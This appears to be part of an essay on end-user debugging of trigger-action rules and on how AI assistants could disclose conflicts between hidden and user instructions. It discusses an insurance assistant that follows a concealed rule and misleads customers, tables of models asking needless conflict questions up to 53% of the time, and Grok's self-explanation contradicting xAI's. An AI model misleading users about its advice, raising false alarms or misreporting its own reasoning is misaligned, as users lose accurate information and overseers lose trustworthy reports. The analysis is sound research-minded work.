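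Participants explained the problem correctly in 78% of cases when they saw only the warning, and in 84% when they also ran the simulation. The largest difference was for an endless loop that copied a photo between three services. Four of the eight people who relied on the warning understood the loop, compared with five of the seven who used the simulation. These numbers are very small, and participants chose whether to run the simulation, so the groups may have differed from the start. The simulation brought no improvement for contradictory actions, such as those on the office door. Participants said the simulation helped them see every step and remember rules they had entered earlier. *My IoT Puzzle* also reports that feedback and explanations helped people correct conflicts.

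Participants sometimes kept rules despite a warning. Twelve of the 15 kept two rules that both turned on the kitchen lamp, one of them with changing colours. Only two participants kept a pair that would have posted about the same song twice on Twitter. McCall, Zeng and colleagues surveyed 447 people in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* and likewise found that respondents did not necessarily object to the patterns such tools flag.

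### Repairing rules with a history of events

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, gave people a harder job. Thirty participants spent a total of 84 hours in a simulated house where the rules were nearly right. In one task, for example, a blind sometimes opened while the residents were asleep. Participants had to experience the fault, find its cause and repair the rules. The researchers divided them into three groups of ten:

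- One group edited the rules by hand, as most people have to do at home.
- Another group looked through a timeline of past events and marked what should or shouldn't have happened. A program then suggested repairs.
- For the remaining group, the program worked out the faults from the participants' own actions, such as closing a blind that had just opened, and suggested repairs.

No more than two in ten people working by hand fully solved any task except the easiest, which five in ten solved. The group with the timeline did significantly better on three of the five tasks, and the group whose actions the program analysed did significantly better on one. Inferring faults from people's actions helped less when the residents were asleep or away, because they didn't correct what the house did at the time. If a user never noticed that an assistant had dropped an instruction, the record would likewise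 contain no correction.

In seven of the 50 sessions without help, participants believed that rules were connected when each acted independently. Some thought that a rule to close the blind at 10 p.m. would stop another rule from opening it later that night, but the later event opened the blind again. People may make the same mistake with a prompt, for instance by adding "write short answers" and assuming that it cancels an older request for detail.

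Tasks took an average of 11 minutes with the timeline, compared with five minutes by hand. The study also can't separate the value of the timeline from that of the suggested repairs. Participants rejected every correct repair in 10 of 100 sessions, which shows that correct explanations don't always persuade users.

EUDebug's simulation would be difficult to copy in an AI assistant. EUDebug can simulate a chain of rules because each rule always has the same effect. A language model may resolve the same conflict differently the next time, and there is no sequence of separate rules to replay. But an assistant's harness could still provide a timeline like Zhang and colleagues', listing the instructions it loaded, the tools the model called and the user's later corrections.

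### One hidden rule, disclosed in three ways

Suppose a customer using the assistant on an insurance company's website has turned on a setting to compare several companies' products. The system prompt, which customers can't see, includes a rule to recommend only the company's own policies. The customer asks which travel insurance to buy for a skiing holiday.

Under a precedence rule such as OpenAI's, the company's instruction prevails, so the assistant recommends the company's ski policy. The customer may reasonably think that this policy came out best in a comparison. The company could disclose the conflict in any of these ways:

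| Form | What the customer would receive |
|---|---|
| Notice in the reply | "I can recommend only this company's policies, so I haven't compared others." |
| Explanation on request | The same information, if the customer asks why there are no other companies |
| Log | An entry with the customer's setting, the company rule and the fact that the reply named one company |

The notice is the most useful here because it arrives before the customer buys anything. An explanation on request would reach only customers who already suspected a problem. Carol had a reason to ask because her telephone was silent, but a customer who receives a confident recommendation does not. Few people would open a log before buying insurance, although the log would be valuable later if the customer complained or an employee wanted to know how often the setting had failed.

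If the rule always overrides the setting, a simpler remedy is to disable the setting and explain why beside the switch, so the customer never expects a comparison. That wouldn't work for a conflict that arises only in some conversations. Grok's instructions to match a post's tone and to remain neutral were compatible in most threads, so xAI couldn't have marked either one as permanently inactive.

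### How many notices would be false

A notice can do harm if the conflict isn't real. He and colleagues tried adding a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask the user about any they found. It worked well on the requests that contained one, but the models also began to ask about conflicts that didn't exist:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked needlessly, with the prompt |
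|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Half the requests in this comparison contained a conflict. The share is probably much lower in ordinary use, which would make more of the models' questions needless. If one request in ten had a conflict, then out of 1,000 requests GPT-4o would ask a question in 96 of the 100 with a conflict and in 360 of the 900 without one. Nearly four in five of its questions would be needless. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the fewest false alarms, the figure would still be 70%. Users would soon learn to dismiss the questions, including the useful ones.

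A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy wouldn't determine which real conflicts deserve a notice. The people who kept both lamp rules didn't mind that interaction. A coding agent that reported every small clash over comments or tone would be tiresome, even if each report were correct. It makes more sense to interrupt when the assistant hasn't followed an explicit request, the difference matters, and the result doesn't make the failure obvious. The insurance recommendation meets all these conditions. An answer in Spanish instead of Portuguese meets only some of them, because the user can see at once that the setting failed. A short reason would still keep them from changing the setting again and again.

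Asking the user a question, unlike giving a notice, also stops the work until the user replies. That is appropriate before an agent deletes files, but when the only problem is a slightly long summary, the agent could finish the job and mention the conflict in one sentence.

### Keeping a rule confidential

Companies may have good reasons to keep some instructions private. If an insurer's assistant sends unusual claims to an investigator, a notice about that rule could teach dishonest customers how to avoid it. Keeping the rule about the company's own policies secret is harder to defend, because the secrecy mainly misleads customers about the advice they are getting.

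The company can often disclose the result while keeping the instruction's wording private. The sample notice tells customers that the assistant made no comparison, which they need to know before going elsewhere, but doesn't reveal how the company ranks its policies or what else is in the prompt. A log could likewise show customers "company rule, text withheld" and give authorised staff the full text.

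An instruction to give notices can conflict with other instructions. Many prompts include a rule against discussing the model's instructions, and a model that follows it strictly may leave out the notice. A length limit could have the same effect. If a program will read the output, an extra sentence could make that output unusable. The harness could avoid these problems by displaying the notice outside the reply, as Copilot does with its references, but it would first need a reliable way to detect the conflict.

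### Why the model's own explanation isn't enough

The easiest explanation to build is one the model writes when the user asks, but it may be wrong. Grok's explanation of its July 2025 posts, for example, contradicted xAI's. In the tests by He and colleagues, models reported conflicts in requests that had none. An assistant could therefore tell the insurance customer about a company rule that doesn't exist, or attribute its answer to a real rule that had no influence on it.

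A model also can't report what the harness left out. If a private file stops Claude Code from loading the team's AGENTS.md, the model has no access to the missing rules and may conclude that the team has none. The harness has a record of what it loaded, which version it used and what it cut for length. An explanation should therefore start from that record, and the model should at most put it into plain language.

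Users still can't be sure from the record which instruction determined the reply. A program can check whether the assistant named another insurer, but would have more trouble judging whether a comparison was fair. Lee and colleagues found that an answer may appear to combine two instructions but clearly follow one more than the other, so an entry such as "both instructions followed" could falsely reassure users.

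If a reply is disputed, the company could rerun the customer's request several times with the rule and several times without it. If other insurers appeared only when the rule was absent, that would be much better evidence of the rule's effect than the assistant's own account. These reruns would be too slow and expensive to do for every reply, and the company would need to have kept the exact prompt, settings and model version from the original conversation.
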